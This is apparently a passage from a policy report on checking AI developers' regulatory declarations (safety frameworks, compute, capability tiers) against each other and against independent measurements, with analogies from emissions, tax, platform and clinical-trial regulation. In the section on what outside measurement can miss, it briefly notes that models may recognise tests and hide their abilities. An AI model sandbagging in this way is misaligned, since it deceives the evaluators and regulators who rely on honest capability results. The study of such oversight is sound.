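| Thresholds | Set for each category; for automated research, fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Tiers of capability |
| What crossing one triggers | Weapons: at least the ASL-3 safeguards. Sabotage: an account of the model's capabilities and how Anthropic monitors it. Research: work towards the goals in a public roadmap | No binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |

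"Thinner" describes the last row better than the second, because the legal document covers more dangers than the voluntary policy. Anthropic lists harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code singles out, in its July 2026 account of the FCF but not in the December 2025 announcement. By contrast, Williams and Freund report that the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations in February 2026.

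Anyone comparing developers' declarations needs both the voluntary policies and the compliance frameworks. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, but its compliance framework already covered cyberattacks and set out tiers. An analyst who collected only voluntary determinations would have recorded nothing for cyber risk, even though the company could assign a tier under its compliance framework.

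### xAI's three versions

xAI rewrote one framework twice rather than keeping two side by side. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) was voluntary. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adapted it to California's law, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the EU code. MASK, in the table, is a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
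|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | xAI's own policy | California | EU code |
| Risk categories | Malicious use; loss of control | The same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |
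| Numerical limits | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies less than half the time on MASK | The same | None |
| Condition for release | Staying within the limits | Staying within the limits, with some room for exceptions | xAI judges the risk acceptable |

The first legal version was in some ways stricter than the voluntary one. It kept both limits and adopted California's broader definition of a catastrophe. The limits were not absolute, since xAI wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular test identified. But outsiders could compare a published score with a published limit until June 2026, about a month before the AI Office gained the power to fine providers.

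The EU code may account for part of the change. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets out the code's measures, one of which has signatories base decisions about development and release on whether they find the systemic risks acceptable. xAI's new condition for release closely follows that measure. But the measure didn't require xAI to delete the limits, since a company could use a numerical limit to decide what is acceptable.

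Two consecutive sentences in xAI's June text match OpenAI's legal framework, published a month earlier, word for word. In one, xAI commits to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its document, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't define such tiers. Shared wording is therefore poor evidence that two companies apply the same thresholds.

If xAI still uses the December text for California, it applies a numerical rule for one authority and relies on judgement for another. If the June text replaced it everywhere, xAI has changed its threshold.

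### Is the binding document deliberately thin?

According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a vaguer policy, the FCF, for legal compliance instead of submitting its detailed one. An auditor would probably find that the company had complied because "the FCF was designed to be easy to pass". The detailed promises stayed in a document that the company could change without breaking the law.

A firm's declarations may differ partly because laws require different things. OpenAI gives this reason for having two documents of its own, saying that its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes and applies regardless of a model's training compute. Differences between laws can explain why declarations list different risks, but they explain missing safeguards less well, because the duties overlap heavily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think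 tank CSIS, lists a safety framework among four measures that recur across American state bills and international rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the EU and Californian requirements in one template and marks which passages come from each. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with either set of requirements, but the template does attach specific safeguards to its sample tiers. For one level of cyber capability, the developer must secure the model against most thieves before building it, and check customers' identities before giving them access to the advanced cyber functions.

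The other reply is that a company may fairly promise less where the state punishes a breach. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its voluntary policy. But under SB 53, breaking a published framework can cost up to $1 million per violation. A careful lawyer would strike out any promise the company might be unable to keep, and this might leave the public better informed. Williams and Freund make a similar point about the RSP itself, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Gallagher reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that a law should leave the details open because the technology changes too quickly. Gallagher partly agrees, arguing that neither legislators nor the regulated companies should write the technical standards.

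This second reply is stronger for safeguards that nobody has built yet than for those already running. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach its weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. It already has those safeguards in place, so repeating the promise in the FCF would carry little risk of an accidental breach. If Gallagher's description is right, leaving the promise out keeps the company free to replace the safeguards with better ones, or to weaken them, without breaking the law, and the FCF's text is the same whichever it intends.

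Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning such commitments. Two months later it openly dropped its own commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this, because the commitment was in its voluntary policy.

### What a mismatch could prove

A company that promises less in one document than in another has not declared anything false. To catch a false declaration, an analyst needs two determinations about the same version of a model, made at about the same time under the same definition.

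OpenAI's documents come closest to allowing this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and the public summary of its EU framework. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Tier 2 for weapons is defined almost exactly like "High" in the Preparedness Framework. A High rating triggers safeguards, but the Governance Framework ties no particular safeguard to Tier 2 and commits OpenAI only to reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

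Suppose OpenAI publicly rated a model High for biological risk but told the AI Office that the model was in Tier 1. Different definitions could not explain the mismatch, so at least one declaration would be wrong. That would justify asking for the test records, though the mismatch would not show which declaration was wrong or whether the error was deliberate.

Authorities can compare compute figures in a similar way. If a developer told the European Commission that it had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but published nothing that California requires of developers above 10²⁶, the authorities would have good reason to ask why. The two laws might count operations differently, or the developer might be outside California's law for another reason.

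A mismatch between the documents is much stronger evidence of error than agreement is evidence of honesty. In the trade data, only one of the two records determined the tax. An AI developer writes all its own declarations, and declaring a high level tends to be to its disadvantage in each. If it understates a model's abilities to every authority, the records match. A better comparison would be with something the company wrote for customers or investors, whom it wants to impress with what the model can do.

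### Filings that authorities could share

Most of the records that such a comparison needs are confidential:

- In the EU, the public may see only summaries of developers' frameworks, as well as of their model reports, so a thin public framework may have a fuller version behind it.
- In California, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they must describe what kind of redaction they made and keep the full text for five years.
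- The summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to California are confidential, as Anthropic notes in its endorsement of the law.
- From January 2027, California will publish yearly reports on safety incidents, but with anonymous and aggregated data, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Nobody could use them to compare one company's filings.

California also has no routine check of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's provisions for cooperation as only partial. Incident reporting allows some sharing, but developers do not have to join an organisation that exchanges information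 about AI risks.

Fisman and Wei could match two countries' records because both used the same international product codes and the United Nations collected the results. AI authorities would need a similar shared record, but it could be short. For each model, they could exchange the exact version, the date, the declared category or level, the definition behind it, and the compute figure with a note of what it includes. None of this would disclose how to build the model or get around its safeguards. Officials would request the underlying evidence only where the entries conflicted.

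The Commission and California would need legal permission to exchange confidential filings. Alternatively, each could require developers to attach whatever they had told other authorities about the same model. Once developers knew their answers would be compared, they would make them consistent, so the most revealing filings would be those they had submitted before the comparison was announced.

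## Checking declarations against an independent measurement

A developer that reports the same false figure to every authority will pass any comparison of its filings. Catching it requires a reference measurement, which is a measurement of the same quantity by someone who gains nothing from the result. Rankings, bunching estimates and shared-loan comparisons are ways to infer what an honest declaration would have been, whereas a reference measurement supplies that figure directly. If an insurer declares that 10% of its members have a disease and independent doctors find it in only 5%, at least half of the declared diagnoses are false.

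An outsider checking a declaration has to measure the same quantity as the firm, under the same definition, and with an error smaller than the difference in dispute. Even then, the measurement can show that the declaration is wrong but not why the firm made it.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Every new car in Europe has an official fuel consumption figure, which for many years came from a laboratory test on rollers. No European policy depended directly on that figure until 2007, when the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the cars each manufacturer sold, with emissions measured by the same test. Manufacturers that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

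Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, got their reference measurement from a Dutch company that issues fuel cards. At each fill-up the card recorded the litres, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. Most of the drivers had company cars and their employers paid for the fuel, so they had no obvious reason to misstate the distance. After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers. For each purchase they calculated

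gap = (consumption on the road − laboratory figure) ÷ laboratory figure

A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that burns 6 has a gap of 50%.

The average gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption was between 12% and 20% for car models released up to 2006, and almost 55% for 2014 models. Laboratory consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km to under 4 between 2006 and 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the improvement since the policy began was false.

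Busier roads, a different mix of models or a change in driving habits might also widen the gap. Reynaert and Sallee compared newer and older versions of the same model, and controlled for the month of driving and each driver's yearly distance. Even then, the gap was 34 to 46 percentage points larger for 2014 models than for the oldest cars, depending on the method. Company-car drivers may burn more fuel than other people, so the size of the gap is less certain than its growth.

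The gap between declared and independently measured values grew at all ten car brands compared, but the spread between car models did not widen. A regulator who only compared manufacturers with one another, as bank supervisors compare banks, would therefore have missed most of the problem.

A gap between a carmaker's declared figure and an independent measurement doesn't prove that the carmaker broke the rules, because the rules were loose. Carmakers could tape over the seams of a test car, remove its side mirrors and over-inflate its tyres, and they funded the laboratories that ran the tests. An AI developer has similar freedom when it chooses how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities in a capability test.

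Reynaert and Sallee also examined who gains from gaming. Drivers who trust a false rating buy the wrong car or pay too much for it. But gaming also makes a strict rule cheaper to meet, and manufacturers pass some of the saving on in lower prices. In their simulations, the price effect was about ten times the loss from mistaken choices, so buyers gained overall even when they believed the false ratings. Everyone else bore the cost of the missing emission cuts, which were worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. The policy also roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

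If the same holds for AI, customers are unlikely to expose a developer that understates a model's abilities. They would get the model sooner or with fewer restrictions, and its misuse would mostly endanger people they don't know.

### How researchers caught Volkswagen

The Volkswagen scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rather than fuel consumption. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable equipment measuring their emissions. All three cars had passed the laboratory test. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another roughly 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

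The engineers could not tell why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but Californian officials retested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. American regulators then refused to approve the company's next diesel models. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was in a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

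The road test proved that the cars broke the limit in normal use, and the BMW made it less likely that road conditions or faulty equipment explained the result. Proving intent required the admission and the software, which the regulators got because they could withhold something the company needed.

### Random tax audits in Denmark

Tax offices usually audit people they suspect, so they learn little about everyone else. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) by working with the Danish tax authority. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, and the authority thoroughly audited a random half. The auditor's figure was the reference measurement, though it was incomplete because even a careful audit misses some cash income.

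Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer or bank had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The same people often had both kinds of income, so differences in honesty explain the gap poorly. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income. The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people letters warning of a possible audit. Recipients declared more of the income that only they reported, but the letters had no effect on the rest.

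Kleven and colleagues therefore suggest that most Danes do not cheat because they can't. For AI developers, the nearest thing to an employer's report would be a cloud company's bill for the chips a developer rented. The bill does not show how many operations went into any one model, but it puts a ceiling on them:

most operations possible = chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's top speed per second

Suppose the chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Two million chip-hours allow at most 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so a developer that rented no more than that, and owned no chips, could not have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Ten million chip-hours allow 3.6 × 10²⁵. If the chips ran at 35% of their top speed, which is typical, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer might have spent some of those hours on experiments or on serving customers, so the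 rental bill would be a reason to ask for its training records. Large developers that own their data centres have no rental bill to check.

Random selection is useful even without third-party reports. If an authority checked 100 randomly chosen Article 6(3) exemptions and found 10 wrong, it could estimate that between 5% and 18% of all exemptions were wrong, which it could not do from patterns in the register.

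### Platforms that count their own users

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel to AI regulation because it makes technology companies declare a number that determines their legal category. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including assessing the risks they create. As the European Commission explains, each service updates its figure at least every six months. A service that the Commission designates as very large has four months to comply with these duties, and loses the status after a full year below 45 million users.

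At first, the Commission gave companies no method for counting users. According to *VLOPs or flops*, by the digital rights group Access Now, some companies declared only that they were below the threshold, and few explained their calculations. The chat service Discord (2026) still did this for the second half of 2025, putting its figure at "well below 45 million". Without an exact figure, an outsider can't check for bunching just below the threshold, and can contradict Discord's declaration only by showing that the true figure is close to the threshold or above it.

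The messaging service Telegram declared 41 million users in February 2024. That August it replaced the number with "significantly fewer than 45 million". In BNN Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024), a Commission official said that leaving out the number was itself a breach of the law. Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reports that the Commission's research department began its own technical investigation of the true figure. The headline goes further than the article, in which officials were still investigating. Commercial estimates of web traffic could not establish the user count, because they did not separate people who used Telegram's public channels, which the DSA covers, from people who only sent private messages. The Commission later confirmed, in answer to a question in the European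 Parliament, that it had not designated Telegram.

The Commission has overruled other declarations. It designated Pornhub in December 2023, although the site's owner, Aylo, had published a much lower figure. Aylo put the average for the six months to January 2024 at 32 million, and told Brussels Signal that it had given the Commission extensive data to support its count (*Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement*, 2024). Aylo asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (*Aylo Freesites v Commission*, 2024).

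Much of the disagreement is about whom to count. The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the second part of its business is a platform under the DSA. *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Zalando claimed far fewer users than the Commission estimated. The Commission counted everyone who saw the other sellers' goods, whether or not they bought any. Since Zalando's website mixed the two kinds of goods, that meant all its visitors, according to the law firm RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando’s VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act*. In September 2025 the General Court accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Zalando's declaration was wrong under the court's reading of the law, even if Zalando had counted accurately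 under its own reading.

The adult site Stripchat lost a similar case. Its operator, Technius, argued that newer data showed the site should never have had the status, which the Commission had already revoked in 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). Technius also called the Commission's third-party data inconsistent. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that took part in the case against Technius, replies in *EU Court of Justice* that the company had supplied the disputed data itself. The headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty and equal treatment under the threshold rules among the questions before the court. The court upheld the original designation on 14 October 2026 (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*).

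Companies also declare themselves over the threshold. In August 2026 the Commission designated three services whose companies had done so: Roblox with 46.6 million users, Reddit with 57.2 million and ChatGPT with 159.1 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Roblox was less than 4% above the threshold, so a small change in how it counted users might have kept it below. Large user numbers attract advertisers and investors, so a platform has more reason to declare a high figure than a developer has to declare high training compute.

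As late as August 2026, Brandstätter warned in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the lack of a clear counting method could decide which smaller services cross 45 million users. AI regulators could have the same trouble with training compute if developers and outside estimators disagree about whether to include, say, the compute used to generate training data. Regulators would need to settle what counts before treating a mismatch between declared and estimated compute as evidence of misreporting.

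### Inferring misreporting from its consequences

Sometimes the declared quantity can't be measured but its effects can. Zapzalka and colleagues, in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use such effects to estimate how many declarations are false. Their example is again the private insurers in Medicare. People who have cancer are more likely to die within the year. Recording a false cancer diagnosis brings the insurer money but doesn't change the patient's risk of death. So the more false diagnoses an insurer reports, the less deadly cancer appears among its members.

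The misreporting rate is the share of reported diagnoses that are false:

misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) ÷ δ′

| Term | Meaning | Source | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ′, the true effect | How much the disease raises the risk of death for people like those the insurer reports as having it | Data from a setting without the incentive | 24 percentage points |
| τ, the apparent effect | How much more often the reported people die than similar people without the diagnosis | The insurer's own data | 18 points |
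| δ′, the true effect among the unreported | How much the disease would raise the risk for people like those the insurer reports as healthy | Data from a setting without the incentive | 20 points |

In the example, the apparent effect is 6 points too small. Each false diagnosis lowers it, because a person without the disease doesn't have the added risk of death it causes. The disease would raise a typical healthy member's risk by about 20 points, so 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, of the diagnoses must be false. The method needs a strong consequence because it divides by δ′. If the disease barely affected the risk of death, δ′ would be close to zero, and a tiny error in the numerator would greatly change the result.

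Unlike the ranking of insurers by Chang and colleagues, the estimate separates misreporting from genuine adjustment. An insurer that prevents disease has fewer sick members, but those who do fall ill are still at higher risk. The method works only if:

- firms misreport in one direction, so nobody with the disease goes unreported;
- the data include everything that affects both who has the disease and who dies;
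- among similar people, the disease is equally deadly in both settings.

Zapzalka and colleagues first simulated fraudulent loan applications using the personal details of 30,000 real credit card customers. They set the true misreporting rate at 20%, and their estimate stayed close to that rate however much genuine adjustment they added. An anomaly detector failed because the false applications looked ordinary.

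For the real test, they used people who had moved from government-run Medicare to a private insurer. The private insurer could not have inflated these people's earlier diagnoses, which were made while they were in the government scheme. This fixes a weakness in Chang and colleagues' study, where the same providers had supplied the records used to match patients. The outcome was death in the first year with the private insurer.

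They estimated that 14.8% of diagnoses of advanced cancer or acute leukaemia were false (95% confidence interval 3% to 25%), as were 16.5% of diagnoses of severe malnutrition (5% to 24%). Both diagnoses raised the insurer's payment. For two diagnoses that did not, delirium and fluid or air around the lungs, the estimates were −1.1% and −1.8%, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a good check on the method, since an error in it would probably have affected these two diagnoses too.

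The results are less consistent beyond those four. Estimates for all eight paid diagnoses ranged from −1.7% to 21.4%, and about half of the intervals included zero. When Zapzalka and colleagues analyzed the cancer diagnosis separately for five insurers, only two had rates significantly above zero.

The method could also make an honest insurer look dishonest. Private insurers say they find illnesses the government scheme misses. If they find milder cases, or treat patients better, fewer of the people they diagnose will die, and the formula will count the difference as false diagnoses. Suppose the disease raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points in the government scheme, but by only 15 under a private insurer because its care is better. The formula gives (20 − 15) ÷ 20, so the estimated share of false diagnoses would be a quarter even if every diagnosis were true.

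An error in the reference data has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. Zapzalka and colleagues assume there is no incentive to misreport in government-run Medicare, but doctors and hospitals there also gain from extra diagnoses, as Chang and colleagues had pointed out. If 10% of the government scheme's diagnoses and 25% of an insurer's were false, the disease would look less deadly in both, and the estimate for the insurer would be about 17%.

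The idea could be useful for the EU's risk tiers. A recruitment tool that only does preparatory work should have little influence on who gets an interview. Suppose independent researchers classify a sample of tools and find that employers interview 10% of the top candidates from preparatory tools and 50% of those from tools that rank applicants. If vendors classify their tools accurately, the interview rate should be 40 points lower for tools they declare preparatory. If the rate for one vendor's "preparatory" tools is only 30 points lower, a quarter of them probably do more than the vendor declares. Employers' records would provide the interview rates, but the estimate would only be reliable for a vendor with many tools or versions.

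Declarations about capability thresholds are harder to check. A model with dangerous cyber skills should help outsiders find more software flaws, but the damage a model does in use also depends on its developer's safeguards. A dangerous model with good safeguards could therefore have the same record of damage as a harmless one. There are also no capability declarations to compare against from a setting where developers had nothing at stake.

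### Who can measure AI models independently

The table lists four organisations outside the developers that measure frontier models or estimate their compute. A competitor's tests do not count as a reference measurement, because the competitor has a stake in the result.

| Organisation | What it measures | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | Models that developers share by agreement, often before release |
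| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | Similar capabilities, including those of Chinese models | Agreements with developers; models that anyone can download |
| METR, a non-profit organisation | How long and complex a task a model can complete by itself | Access that developers grant, on terms that vary |
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | Training compute and scores on public tests | Mostly public information and publicly available models |

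None of these arrangements lets the organisation demand access to a model that a developer wants to keep private. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but it does not routinely publish its findings.

A few outside results are directly relevant to declarations. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes completed the simulated network attack that the UK institute built. That result is consistent with OpenAI's High rating for the model, although the network had no active defenders and OpenAI's definition of High concerns reasonably well-defended targets.

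METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, and concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research dangerously. This fits OpenAI's declaration that GPT-5 was below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training. But METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its report, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

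CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models had no declaration to check, because the Chinese company had not declared a capability level.

The clearest numerical disagreement concerns a test score rather than a declared level. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The released version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two sets of problems were not identical, so both figures could be accurate. If a capability threshold had been set at 20%, the scores would have fallen on opposite sides of it, and an observer who overlooked these differences might have accused OpenAI of misreporting.

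Outside confirmation would add least where a developer has declared something against its own interest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) declares that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for cyber risk, its highest. The overview names no outside evaluator who confirmed this, but OpenAI would have had little reason to invent a finding that obliged it to tighten its security.

### What an outside measurement can miss

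Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and outsiders usually do it less well than the developer. They may have only days to test the model when the developer had months, a smaller token budget, and no access to a version with the safeguards removed.

Weak elicitation makes a model's failures much less reliable as evidence than its successes. If an outside tester gets a model to complete an attack, a declaration that the model cannot do so is wrong. If the model fails, the tester may not have tried hard enough. An outside result above the declared level is therefore strong evidence against the declaration, while one that matches a low declaration supports it only weakly, even though low declarations most need checking. Models may also be able to recognise tests or hide their abilities in them, which could make the outsider's and the developer's results too low in the same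 way.

Even Epoch AI's best compute estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction. If a developer declared less than 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI estimated 2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could still be 7 × 10²⁴. The estimate would have to exceed about 3 × 10²⁵ to seriously contradict the declaration. Developers just over the threshold are therefore the hardest to catch, and they also have the most temptation to misreport.

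Even if an evaluator measures a capability perfectly, the developer still decides what the result means. For example, an evaluator could establish that novices complete 30% more steps of a laboratory procedure with a model's help. If the developer's threshold is "meaningful" help, it could accept that result and still declare that the model had not reached the threshold.

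## Declarations that are missing or said not to be required

Rankings, bunching estimates and reference measurements all start from something a firm has declared. A firm can avoid declaring anything by deciding that the rule does not cover it. This is often the least burdensome classification, and it leaves an analyst with no value to test. Adda and colleagues, for instance, could look for clustering only among p-values that drug companies had reported.

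To detect missing declarations, an analyst has to list every firm expected to make one, remove those with a lawful reason not to, and check the rest against the declarations made. Any remaining firm without a declaration has either broken the rule or been listed by mistake, and it is often hard to tell which.

### Clinical trials without results

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on the ClinicalTrials.gov registry. The sponsor, which is the company, university or agency in charge of the trial, must do this within a year of the date the last participant was measured for the trial's main outcome. According to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the requirement generally covers trials of drugs and devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, if the trials have some connection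 to the United States, such as an American site. Phase I trials, the earliest tests in people, are exempt.

Sponsors enter the facts that decide coverage, including the trial's phase, location and completion date. The registry's managers know which trials the law covers but do not publish that information, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. The institute, at the University of Oxford, runs a public website that infers coverage from the other entries. Inferring coverage this way became practical only after a 2016 regulation tied each condition in the law to a specific registry field.

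In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used those fields to rebuild the list as it stood on 16 September 2019.

| Step | Trials |
|---|---|
| In the registry | 316,342 |
| Not covered by the law | −294,817 |
| Covered, but not yet due | −16,650 |
| Due, but with an official certificate of delay | −666 |
| Results due | 4,209 |

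Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (41%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523.

DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose entries were too incomplete to show whether results were due. They also left out trials whose coverage depended on a fact that the registry keeps confidential, so they probably undercounted breaches. Two earlier studies had reported much lower compliance, partly because they included trials that the law did not cover. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* shows how large that mistake can be. In October 2020, only four of the universities' 1,468 finished trials without results on the registry appeared to be covered by the American law. Even that figure was uncertain, because a court had recently extended the law to older trials and the tracker did not yet include them.

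The rebuilt list still relies on what sponsors entered. The law holds a sponsor to its own entries even when they are wrong, so it cannot excuse a missing result by blaming an outdated date. But if a sponsor wrongly registered a phase II trial as phase I, the trial would be left off the list, and DeVito and colleagues could not have noticed.

### Which sponsors failed to report

After adjusting for other differences between trials, companies, which had the most money at stake, had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. The quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of the quarter with the fewest. The US government reported 31% of its own trials on time, a lower share than either companies or the other non-government sponsors.

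Inexperience and weak administration fit this pattern better than concealment does. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, also argues that deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers have little career incentive to publish a failed trial. However, companies' overdue results were more likely to stay missing than universities' were. A few companies may have been hiding bad results, but some of the overdue trials may also have belonged to companies that had closed.

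Reporting has improved since 2019. A version of the Bennett Institute's *All individual Trials* page from about March 2024, dated by its counts of days overdue, showed results for 16,135 of 20,855 due trials, or 77%. In 2026 the tracker showed 21.5% missing. Part of the improvement is automatic, because sponsors of older trials have had more years to report late.

The FDA gave a higher figure in 2026, finding no results for 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered. Both figures come from the same registry, so the difference is probably due mainly to which trials each organisation counted. If a tenth of the trials on a list were not covered and never reported results, the list would show 10% of results missing even if every sponsor obeyed the law.

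Results posted after the one-year limit can also be lawful, because the sponsor of a drug that is not yet approved can get a certificate delaying publication by up to two years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded one year, but that average does not show how many sponsors broke the law.

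### No fines in almost twenty years

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing result. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but it had collected nothing. An FDA analyst told them in 2018 that the agency preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

The FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice. It then reviews the trial again and may issue a formal notice of noncompliance or a fine, according to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reported 58 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2021, when the FDA sent its first formal notice. McDermott counts 232 pre-notices, eight formal notices and no fines since 2013. That count may not include the letters to Duchesnay and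 Addex Pharma, which *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) dates to October 2026. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose penalties, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

TranspariMED blames the law's design, because FDA staff have to study each trial's files to tell whether the law covers it. On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a less laborious approach. It searched the registry for trials that looked covered and overdue, and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers to ask them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects hundreds of results to appear. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition for fines, feared that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive".

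### Outcomes that disappear from published trials

A sponsor can also report a trial but leave out some of the outcomes it promised to measure. Researchers register a trial's outcomes in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering ones afterwards. The registration therefore lists the outcomes that the final article should report.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes that researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials whose discrepancies they thought needed one.

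The journals published 23 of the letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven that they received and *The Lancet* 16 of 20, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of their 31. The editors of *Annals* also disputed the method, arguing that registry entries can be vague or out of date, that a trial's full protocol is a better guide, and that mechanical comparison misses legitimate changes. Goldacre and colleagues used pre-trial protocols where they could, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one. The editors' objection weakens any claim about why a particular outcome disappeared, but it does not excuse an undisclosed change, since readers need to know about legitimate changes too.

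The same check would work on AI developers that name their dangerous-capability tests in advance. If a company's framework or previous system card lists a test and the next card omits it without explanation, an outsider can notice the omission without knowing the test's result.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The clinical trial registry at least contains most of the trials that might be covered. New York City has no such registry for its law on hiring algorithms, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

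The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, and has nothing to file if it decides the answer is no.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The others may have used no algorithm, used one but left the main decision to a recruiter, or broken the law. Wright and colleagues concluded that they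 could not tell these cases apart from outside, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

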